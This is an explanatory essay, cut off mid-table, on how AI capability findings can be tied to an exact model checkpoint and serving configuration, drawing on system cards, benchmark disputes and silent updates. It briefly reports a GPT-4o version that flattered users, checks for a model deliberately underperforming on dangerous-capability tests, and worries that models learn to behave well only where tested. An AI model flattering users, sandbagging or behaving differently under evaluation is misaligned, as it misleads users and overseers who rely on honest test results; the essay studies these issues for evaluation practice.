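# Establishing which model version and checkpoint an AI capability finding concerns

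## What a capability finding has to identify

A capability finding is a formal conclusion that an AI model can or cannot do something, usually relative to a threshold set in advance. The threshold might be breaking into a defended computer network without human help, or giving a novice useful guidance on a biological weapon. Developers make these findings about their own models, and government institutes and outside auditors make them too. A finding is useful only if other people can tell which model it concerns. This is hard with current AI systems because developers keep changing what runs behind a product name.

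Suppose that inspectors working under an agreement between states report that "Model X" exceeds the agreed threshold for cyberattack. The developer's home state replies that the inspectors tested an older checkpoint, which the developer has since replaced, and gave it tools that no customer gets. Both sides may be telling the truth, because the inspectors' report and the developer's product page use the same name. Repeating the test wouldn't settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about which checkpoint and tools to test.

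No treaty contains a procedure for such a dispute. The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to national security, and mostly does not cover systems still in development. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. One stricter proposal, the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training computation rather than measured capability. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers enforceable US-China agreements politically untenable at present, partly because China cannot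 accept outside access to confidential model weights. Most relevant material therefore comes from technical research, domestic AI law and the regulation of other products.

### Names, weights and configurations

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model computes. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is a checkpoint. Training usually continues in several rounds, including rounds that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so one product can have many checkpoints, and these can differ considerably in what they will do.

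Customers normally see none of this. They send requests to an application programming interface (API) and name the model they want. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version with a fixed identifier that the provider says will not change, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Others, such as `gpt-5`, are aliases, which the provider may redirect to a different snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. "GPT-5" in ordinary prose is vaguer still because it refers to a whole product line, as does the inspectors' "Model X".

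A model's results also depend on how its weights are run. An operator usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. Filters may block a request or an answer, and a router may send easy questions to a cheaper model. The host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. To act as an agent, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results and lets the model try again. The configuration is the weights plus all of this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also includes the serving software and the hardware, because it counts any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation.

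There is evidence that the setup around a model's weights affects its score. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same weights through two hosting companies on *IB²*, a benchmark of office tasks from the company Iterate.ai. The model scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave, so with a pass mark of 50 it would have failed on one host and passed on the other. A later audit found that DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request, where the benchmark called for thirteen. CoreWeave cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), an eighth of the limit it advertised. Each host had a single run, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from those limits.

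Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that a score applies to a specific combination of eight things: the model with its exact revision, the host and route, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on input and output, the tools, the required output format, and the test software around the model. They treat two systems that differ only in the route as different systems, and hold that a score for one does not transfer to the other.

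### Findings about weights and findings about deployed systems

Whether the inspectors need all of that in their report depends on what they claim to have found.

A finding about weights concerns what those weights can be made to do. The testers switch off the filters and look for the prompts, tools and scaffold that produce the strongest performance. They may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it stops refusing. They then take the best result as the finding. This approach is appropriate if the worry is that someone will steal the weights, or that the developer or its government will use them without the safeguards that customers face. If the finding is about a deployed system, it concerns what a user can get from the service with its filters and limits in place.

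Let *w* be the weights, *k* everything else in the configuration, *s*(*w*, *k*) the score on the cyber test and *T* the threshold. The weights exceed the threshold if *s*(*w*, *k*) ≥ *T* for at least one *k* that a capable user could put together. The deployed system exceeds it if *s*(*w*, *k*\*) ≥ *T*, where *k*\* is the configuration now in service. A positive finding about the deployed system therefore also applies to the weights, because *k*\* is one of the available options. The reverse does not hold, since a good filter can keep the deployed system's score below *T* even when the weights exceed it. Negative findings are weaker in both cases. A low score at *k*\* does not show how *w* would score in another configuration, and no team can test every possible *k*, so a team reporting a negative finding about *w* can say only how hard it tried to find a *k* that reaches *T*.

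If the inspectors' finding about Model X concerns its weights, the complaint about their tools is mostly irrelevant, provided that an attacker could obtain similar tools. The complaint about the older checkpoint still fully applies. If the finding concerns the deployed system, either complaint could invalidate it.

The two findings also require different records. For a finding about weights, the inspectors must identify the exact files, including the numerical precision, and any fine-tuning they did themselves. They must also describe the scaffold, the tools and the number of attempts so that another team can reproduce the score. The filters that customers meet are irrelevant here, but for a deployed system they are part of what the inspectors are measuring. The inspectors then need to record the identifier they called, the host, the account type, the country and the dates. They also need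 to record the system prompt, filters and routing in force at the time, much of which only the provider knows.

Published evaluations do not always separate results for the released snapshot from results for other checkpoints. Abraham and Bucknall describe the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to the card, the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, yet some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a line of checkpoints, but it does not measure the snapshot that customers use. Deployed systems can also differ under the same model name. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have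 those filters.

Access limits what inspectors can claim about a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. If they watch Model X break into a network through its public API, they have a lower bound on what the system behind the API can do, which is enough for a positive finding against a threshold. (If that system combines several models, the finding applies to the combination.) If they watch it fail, they cannot tell whether the cause is weak weights, an effective filter or a short token limit. Stenstrom and colleagues argue that no score for a closed model alone is available, because an outside evaluator never controls the route, the precision and the limits together. Their argument holds when the model fails, but it is too strong for a positive finding against a threshold.

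### When a later party can recover what the testers tested

Ristea and Mavroudis give the problem a formal shape. They start from a set *I* of identifiers and a set *S* of system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

*r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

which takes an identifier to the configuration it refers to, or to ⊥ if it refers to nothing anyone can recover. The resolution is stable for an identifier *i* over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. A context can be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a population of users or a mixture of these, so stability is always relative. A model name may lead to one configuration for every American customer during one week in March and to a dozen over the year.

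A claim about the system called *i*, meant for use in context *C*, is bound if the resolution is stable for *i* over *C* and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise it is unbound. The second condition rules out names that consistently resolve to no model, such as the name of a retired model that always returns an error.

On this account, any statement that a system has some property contains two assertions. The first is that the testers evaluated some configuration and it had the property. The second is that people who use the same name in context *C* will reach that configuration. The first assertion can be true even if the claim is unbound. In the Model X dispute, for example, the state can contest the finding without denying anything in the inspectors' test log.

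Ordinary software security rarely has this problem. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is a public register of software flaws, and an entry such as CVE-2021-44228 describes the flaw and lists the versions it affects. An administrator can tell whether the warning applies by checking the server's version against the list. This works because a released version does not change afterwards. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, offers a stronger guarantee. It names each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a hash, a short string computed from the contents. If the contents change, the hash changes too, so a commit hash always refers to the same code. Git also has branches, which are designed to move to newer commits, and tags, which mark releases and should stay fixed, although people can move or delete them.

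Hosted model names are loose labels, like branches and tags in version control. An alias behaves like a branch, since the model it points to can change. A snapshot is closer to a tag because it stays fixed as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it.

As an example of a bound claim, suppose the developer had published the weights of Model X and the inspectors had downloaded them. The inspectors compute a digest of the files, the short fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and print it in their report. They also list the commit hash of their scaffold, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and the software and hardware they used, and they keep copies of everything. They claim that this configuration passed the cyber test. The identifier is the digest plus the accompanying list. To resolve it, anyone with access to the files recomputes the digest and sets up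 the rest as described, and the context is any such person at any later date. If the state now produces a different checkpoint, its digest will not match. The identifier establishes what the inspectors tested, even if they scored the test badly. A hosted service can offer something similar. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, but Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any of the other fifteen providers and hosts they examined.

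OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but it does not match either label to one of the dated snapshots in the API. The scores may be entirely accurate for whatever OpenAI tested. But an auditor who queries a snapshot a year later and gets a different number will not know whether the original score was wrong, the method differed, or the snapshot is a different system from the one OpenAI tested.

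Read literally, the definition makes a claim bound whenever the identifier keeps leading to the same configuration, even if only the provider can know that it does. Ristea and Mavroudis's own explanation also requires a procedure by which a later party can recover the configuration, and only this stronger reading helps states that mistrust each other. Few developers meet even the weaker one. Of the nine in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Anthropic named the snapshot it had evaluated, which they count as partial compliance because of the mixed figures in its system card. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to trace an API reply to the evaluation of the version that produced it. A verifier also cannot assume good faith. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) of treaty verification methods accounts for attempts to substitute a weaker model during the evaluation.

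Ristea and Mavroudis say that a resolution fails when one identifier leads to materially different configurations, but they do not say how large a difference is material. If every change of server software counted, hardly any hosted system would be stable for long. In their measurements, even OpenAI's dated snapshots returned many different values of `system_fingerprint`, a label that the provider attaches to its backend configuration. For a capability finding, the sensible test is whether the change could move the result across the threshold. A new data centre probably could not, while a doubled token limit might. Judging this takes evidence about the particular capability, which an identifier cannot provide.

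When a model is audited before release, the auditor certifies one version, and the developer later sells a version under the same name. If the regulator can't tell from the name whether the two are the same, it must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if the model hasn't changed, or treat every use of the product as possibly involving an uncertified version. Even if the two matched exactly, the audit would cover only that version. A CVE record lists the affected versions, whereas a capability finding usually concerns one model at one moment, and the developer may release an improved version within weeks.

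The inspectors and the state must therefore settle three questions. Which version of Model X did the inspectors test, and in what configuration? Is the same version, in the same configuration, now running under that name? If not, does the finding still apply to the current version, or to other models people have made from Model X?

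## Which checkpoint was tested before release

The developer of Model X saves many checkpoints before it sells a version to customers. Its own staff test some of them during training, and outside testers usually receive whichever checkpoint is ready when their access begins. If training continues after that, the developer's home state can fairly point out that customers use a checkpoint the outside testers never saw.

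### One training effort, many candidates

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The developer can branch off a new variant at any point. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists several checkpoints with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. Anthropic calls all of these snapshots, but customers get only the final release candidate.

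Helpful-only versions exist because a refusal hides what a model can do. A model that declines to write an exploit scores zero on a hacking test even if it could have written one. OpenAI calls these versions "pre-mitigation". In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report results from both before and after safety training, because the "before" results indicate how bad things could get if the safeguards failed and the "after" results indicate whether the safeguards work. When they wrote, OpenAI had reported both for o1, Anthropic had reported only "before" results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only "after" results for Gemini 1.5.

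Their own experiment measured knowledge and willingness separately. They had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. To test willingness, they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who saw only the refusals would have badly underestimated o1's knowledge of chemistry.

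Some tested versions are never released. A developer can train one specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, to learn how capable the model can become at it. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk when they skip this step. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to it, and the author was unsure from its public reports whether it was doing so.

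A developer can also release one set of weights as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A finding about the weights therefore applies to both products, but a finding about Fable as deployed does not apply to Mythos.

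### The o1 dispute of December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card that seemed to show it doing worse on several tests than o1-preview, the version it replaced. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had cut the model's numerical precision or its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. The tests for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

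OpenAI maintained that those results still applied. It described the later changes as incremental improvements in following instructions and output formats, made on the same base model.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected that a card meant to establish whether o1 was safe to release largely reported tests of a weaker model labelled o1. He asked OpenAI which results came from the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. Roon defended the card by saying that the Preparedness tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to measure its ability precisely. OpenAI was also releasing models so quickly that it had to write more and more of these cards.

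The later training improved the skills that had held the tested checkpoint back, which weakens that defence. The defence would be reasonable if the checkpoint had fallen far short of every threshold and the later training could not have closed the gap. The UK AI Safety Institute and its US counterpart, housed in the standards agency NIST, tested o1 before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that their version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and scaffold to compensate, but the version tested by the UK institute still solved only 36% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. The institutes warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions.

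METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had a similar experience. It judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools provided. METR too had tested an earlier checkpoint rather than the final o1. Zvi, who had read the card carefully, wrongly assumed that it had tested the final model because METR's results were the most impressive in the card.

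Scores published for o1-preview, three months earlier, give some idea of how much the last stretch of training can matter. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examines the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests in that model's card, most of which OpenAI had run on a near-final version. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about faults in laboratory protocols, the near-final version scored 74.5% and the final one 81%. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, so only the final version beat them, though chance may account for some of the 6.5-point difference between the versions. On a second test, about the unwritten know-how involved in making pathogens, the near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave no score for the final one.

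OpenAI (2025) was clearer in its next card, for o3-mini, which matched results to either the near-final or the launched checkpoint. External red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and two persuasion studies with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. All the other results came from the launched one. OpenAI again judged that the earlier results remained valid after "small incremental" changes. Human studies are slow and expensive to repeat, so the division is understandable, but readers still had to trust OpenAI's judgement that the changes were small.

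For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI decided which tests to repeat on `gpt-5-thinking-pro` partly by how close the model was to a threshold. The pro setting is `gpt-5-thinking` with extra computation for reasoning along several lines at once. OpenAI treated the safety results for the ordinary setting as strong proxies and did not repeat those tests. It did test the pro setting on biology, because the model was already near the "High" threshold there and the extra computation could raise its score. If the checkpoint changes late, the inspectors of Model X could apply the same rule and be less willing to reuse an old score the closer it is to the threshold.

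### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

The checkpoint OpenAI tested for o1 was weaker than the one it released. In two well-known cases from 2025, the version behind the published score did better than the released one.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An unreleased "experimental chat version" had earned that score. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this variant to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the released weights, they ranked 32nd. There was little left to dispute, because the experimental entry had its own identifier and anyone could download the released model and compare the two. The votes measured which answers people liked, so the fall in rank is weak evidence of how dangerous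 either version was.

OpenAI's o3 is harder to settle. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed the model and reported that it had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. At least four things could have differed:

| What may have changed | Evidence | Run that would isolate it |
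|---|---|---|
| Version | The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview on another benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use | Both versions, with everything else equal |
| Compute | OpenAI got its figure with a very generous computing budget, and its December chart also had a lower score close to Epoch AI's | The released version with the December budget |
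| Scaffold | Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal one | The released version in OpenAI's scaffold |
| Question set | OpenAI's result may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer one of 290 | The released version on the older set |

Of the four causes, compute has the best direct support, since OpenAI's own lower score roughly matched Epoch AI's. The version clearly changed as well, but that does not show how many points the change took off the score. The effects could also interact. A version tuned for quick answers might gain less from a large compute budget. If so, there would be no single correct way to divide the 15 points among the four causes.

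Epoch AI could test the effect of the question set without OpenAI's help, but only OpenAI could test the effect of the model version, because it never released the December model. The inspectors in the Model X dispute would have the same problem if the developer blamed a replaced checkpoint for the difference in scores. They could check that explanation only if the developer had kept the old checkpoint and let them run it.

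### How much sibling checkpoints differ

Outsiders cannot compare the internal checkpoints of a commercial frontier model, but they can make and compare checkpoints of small models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of harmless questions and answers. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100. They made another 50 by training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

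The team then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests, from writing insults to helping with terrorism, and a separate model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The score is the share of requests fulfilled, so a higher score is less safe. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised the score in every case, though the data contained nothing harmful. As training went on, the score either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. Training on the model's own answers had a much smaller effect.

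Scores also varied with the seed. The widest gap was for the Llama model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data, a difference of about 40 requests. Chance in the sampling of answers probably explains part of this gap, since a single checkpoint also scored differently from one run to the next. Still, a developer who repeats a training recipe and changes only the seed cannot assume that the new model will refuse as often as the original.

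These scores measure safety behaviour, meaning how readily a model complies, not dangerous capability. A model with a billion parameters may agree to write an attack and produce code that doesn't work, and the judge could still count the request as fulfilled. A nine-point swing in compliance could matter a good deal for a finding about what customers can get from a deployed Model X, but it has much less bearing on what the weights can do once testers have removed the refusals. Both models were also small. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service, its harmfulness score fell, perhaps because the service has extra safeguards.

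### The highest score across checkpoints

Developers can deal with this variation by testing many checkpoints and reporting the best result. Anthropic took many of its dangerous-capability figures for Opus 4.6, and later for Opus 4.7, from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Some checkpoints did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, and others on hacking or autonomous work.

Suppose a developer tests checkpoints *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and let *s*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ) be the score of checkpoint *i* on test *j*. The reported figure is

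*M*ⱼ = max *s*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ), taken over all the checkpoints *i*.

Imagine three checkpoints of Model X:

| Checkpoint | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Early, helpful-only | 70 | 40 |
| Late, helpful-only | 50 | 60 |
| Released | 55 | 45 |
| Reported maximum | 70 | 60 |

No checkpoint has the profile in the last row. If the threshold is 65 on both tests, the report correctly warns that this line of training can produce a model above it in biology, but does not establish that the released version is above it. A customer who tested the released version and got 55 would not have evidence of cheating.

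Maxima are more useful for negative findings. If *M*ⱼ is below the threshold, every checkpoint in the test scored below it, including the released one if it was among them. This is a better reason for reassurance than one score from a near-final version, and it would have answered much of the criticism of the o1 card. It still depends on how hard the testers tried, and it does not cover any checkpoint the developer trains afterwards.

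The highest score among several checkpoints also tends to be inflated by chance. If a developer runs a noisy test on five equally capable checkpoints, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their true level. A developer that tests ten checkpoints of one model and three of the next may therefore see the highest score fall even though capability hasn't changed. To compare the two models, readers need to know how many checkpoints of each were tested, and need a separate score for each released checkpoint.

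Pooling results across checkpoints hides similar differences. Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming on its dangerous-capability tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's description of sampling 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of four checkpoints (two partly trained, the final one and a helpful-only one). A low overall rate of suspicious transcripts in this mixture would be encouraging about the training run, but it would be weaker evidence about the final checkpoint, which supplied only some of the transcripts.

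### Choosing a checkpoint because it passes

Developers test models during training partly so that they can fix the problems they find. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes and then release it, every released checkpoint will have passed, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. Suppose a flawed checkpoint has a one-in-ten chance of passing a set of safety tests by luck, and a developer tests ten such checkpoints. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the true figure would differ, but a pass after ten attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

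In 2025, critics responding to the Claude 4 system card worried that a model might learn to behave well only in the situations the tests covered. Anthropic researchers replied that they had not trained against a fixed set of alignment tests, that their red-teamers kept changing their methods, and that they relied less on tests whose results had already guided the training. One of them conceded that this only postpones the problem. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its best red-teamers stop finding faults, which leaves only the faults they cannot find.

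Developers normally favor checkpoints that score high on capability tests, because they want skilled models. A threshold that triggers expensive obligations could change that. If several checkpoints of Model X scored close to the cyber threshold, the developer would have a reason to release one that happened to fall below it, and that checkpoint would probably score higher on a second test. The inspectors can guard against this by taking the checkpoint the developer has committed to releasing and running a new test that was not used to choose it. They should also ask for the scores of the checkpoints the developer rejected.

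## Changes after release under an unchanged model name

Even if the developer of Model X releases exactly the checkpoint that the inspectors tested, people can dispute a month later whether the finding still applies, because the developer can change what runs under that name. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update if the change materially affects what users get and the provider does not disclose it. An announced change can make a finding just as out of date, but it lets the inspectors know when to check again.

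### New weights

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the weights behind GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a version that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out this version on April 24 and 25. Late on April 27 it changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred in turn to the old version, the new version, the new version with a corrected prompt, and the old version again. During the rollout and the rollback, different users could also get different versions at the same time.

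OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its pre-release tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness had generally looked good, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The incident is therefore good evidence that behaviour can change a great deal without the provider noticing in time, but it does not show that the model became better or worse at anything dangerous. A more agreeable model might be easier to talk into fulfilling a harmful request, which would matter for a finding about the deployed system, but OpenAI's account gives no figures on this.

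New weights can also change capability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the API name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases in the nineteen months from May 2024, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. In its *Change Log*, DeepSeek reports that the update of June 28, 2024 raised the model's score from 55.02% to 71.02% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 79.88% to 84.76% on HumanEval, a programming test. If a regulator had set a threshold of 60% on MATH, a finding that `deepseek-chat` fell below it would have become false that day.

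DeepSeek listed these updates, but a finding that cites only the alias doesn't identify which version was tested. When DeepSeek moved the alias to V3.2-Exp on September 29, 2025, it kept the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, running at a temporary address until October 15. The sample code in DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* shows a request for `deepseek-chat` at that address returning a reply labelled `deepseek-v3.1-terminus`. Inspectors who had recorded only the alias would have had 16 days to rerun their test on both versions through DeepSeek's own service.

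DeepSeek later pointed both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` at V4-Flash, the first with reasoning mode off and the second with it on, and scheduled both names for retirement in July 2026. In August the company again changed a model without renaming it, replacing a preview of V4-Pro with the finished version and noting that "Model names remain unchanged" (DeepSeek, 2026). A new V4-Flash, dated July 31, differed from its predecessor only in post-training, so the two could not be told apart by architecture or number of parameters.

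### Prompts, reasoning effort, precision and tools

A provider can change a model's score without changing its weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The post does not specify whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. In either case, the drop could change a finding only if the model was already close to the threshold.

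A prompt can also raise a score. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 points, called flags, per attempt. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5 on it twice. In the second run, the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average rose from 10.44 flags to 10.75, also about 3%.

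The o3 scores suggest that the inference budget, the amount of computation a model may spend on an answer, can matter more. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. In its own tests, medium effort had produced "slightly lower intelligence" but much faster answers on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and let them switch back, but most kept the default. It restored the old setting on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug also repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

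These changes and their reversals altered Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on six dates in under seven weeks, but none affected the API. Someone testing Opus 4.6 through the API throughout that period would have had no reason to report a change, even though a Claude Code user could have accurately reported several. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation because each change affected different users at different times.

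Numerical precision usually has a smaller effect. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, compared quantized (lower-precision) versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They found practically no loss with an 8-bit floating-point format and a loss of 1–3% with well-tuned 8-bit integers. Other models and cruder methods may lose more. Quantization could raise a measured capability only indirectly, for example if the host uses the saved compute for longer answers or more attempts. Outsiders often cannot find out which precision a host uses. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published it. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model.

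Tools can determine whether a model completes a task. A model without a command line, for example, can describe an attack on a network but cannot carry it out. In November 2026 DeepSeek's *Change Log* announced web search, web page reading and file input for its existing API, keeping the model name `deepseek-flash`. Developers have to switch these functions on. DeepSeek gave no before-and-after scores, but a model that can look up a vulnerability report has an obvious advantage over one that relies only on its training. Inspectors who tested `deepseek-flash` in October would not have tested it with these API functions.

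### Filters that pass requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, shows how much routing can change a score. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen its traffic for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice.

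Anthropic tested the underlying models on 50 groups of crashes in Firefox, with five attempts at each. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of attempts with the same scaffold. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 because it considered them "nearly identical" to those of Opus 4.8.

A little arithmetic shows what to expect from such a mixture. If a share *p* of the tasks in a test goes to model B and the rest to model A, the expected score is

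(1 − *p*)·*s*(A) + *p*·*s*(B).

The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, so *p* was about 0.99. If they flagged the same share on the Firefox test, the mixture would score about 9%, even though Fable's own weights can score 88%.

The formula assumes that one model does each task from start to finish. On ExploitBench, the classifiers triggered only after an average of 27 turns, and Fable, the stronger model, did the work until then. Anthropic also ran cyber tests in which the classifiers blocked Fable outright instead of handing over to Opus 4.8, and Fable made no progress in them. So the early turns seem to achieve little by themselves. These tests don't show whether Opus could build on a good start by Fable, and they did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

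Even on the same day, results under the name Fable 5 depend on whether the tester uses the API or the app. By default, the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. In the app, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, so testers using the default API settings would record refusals where app users would get answers.

Anthropic's averages for ordinary traffic are a poor guide to how often safeguards will affect an evaluation. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but in 99% of the ExploitBench attempts. Another safeguard was hidden from users. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier AI models, it still answered, but Anthropic deliberately limited how useful the answer was. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this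 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a test of frontier AI development, however, it could have affected most of the questions, and the evaluator would have seen poor answers with no warning. Anthropic had described the practice in the system card, so it was not strictly a silent update, but users could not tell which answers were affected. After a day of protest, the company agreed to make the safeguard visible.

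The system has changed again since then, still under the name Fable 5. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that most of the newly permitted requests concern everyday health, education and clinical work, and that virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5. A June finding about the biology help available through Fable 5 would need rechecking in August, because more questions reach the strong model and a different model than before answers the rest.

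### Faults in the serving software

A model's behavior can also change accidentally. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output, and the third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic had not changed the model's weights. It declared the incident resolved on September 17, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

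The company's tests had missed the problem. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes its explanation that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging may also have hidden the problem. By the mixture formula, if the wrong servers had scored ten points lower than the right ones, sending 16% of requests to them would have lowered the average by only 1.6 points. Users whose requests went to the wrong servers could have had much worse results without the average changing noticeably.

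Faults like these mostly make a model look less capable than it is. If Model X passed the cyber threshold when tested during a fault, the developer has no reason to dispute the result because of the fault. If it fell short, the inspectors should repeat the test once the service is working properly. An inspector testing only through the API might not know of the fault until the provider announced it.

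### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

A provider could help by labelling each reply with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` appears to do this, and OpenAI advises developers in its documentation to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

To check how steady the values are, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They used a single US account and kept every setting the same, including the random seed. They collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 for each name.

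| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
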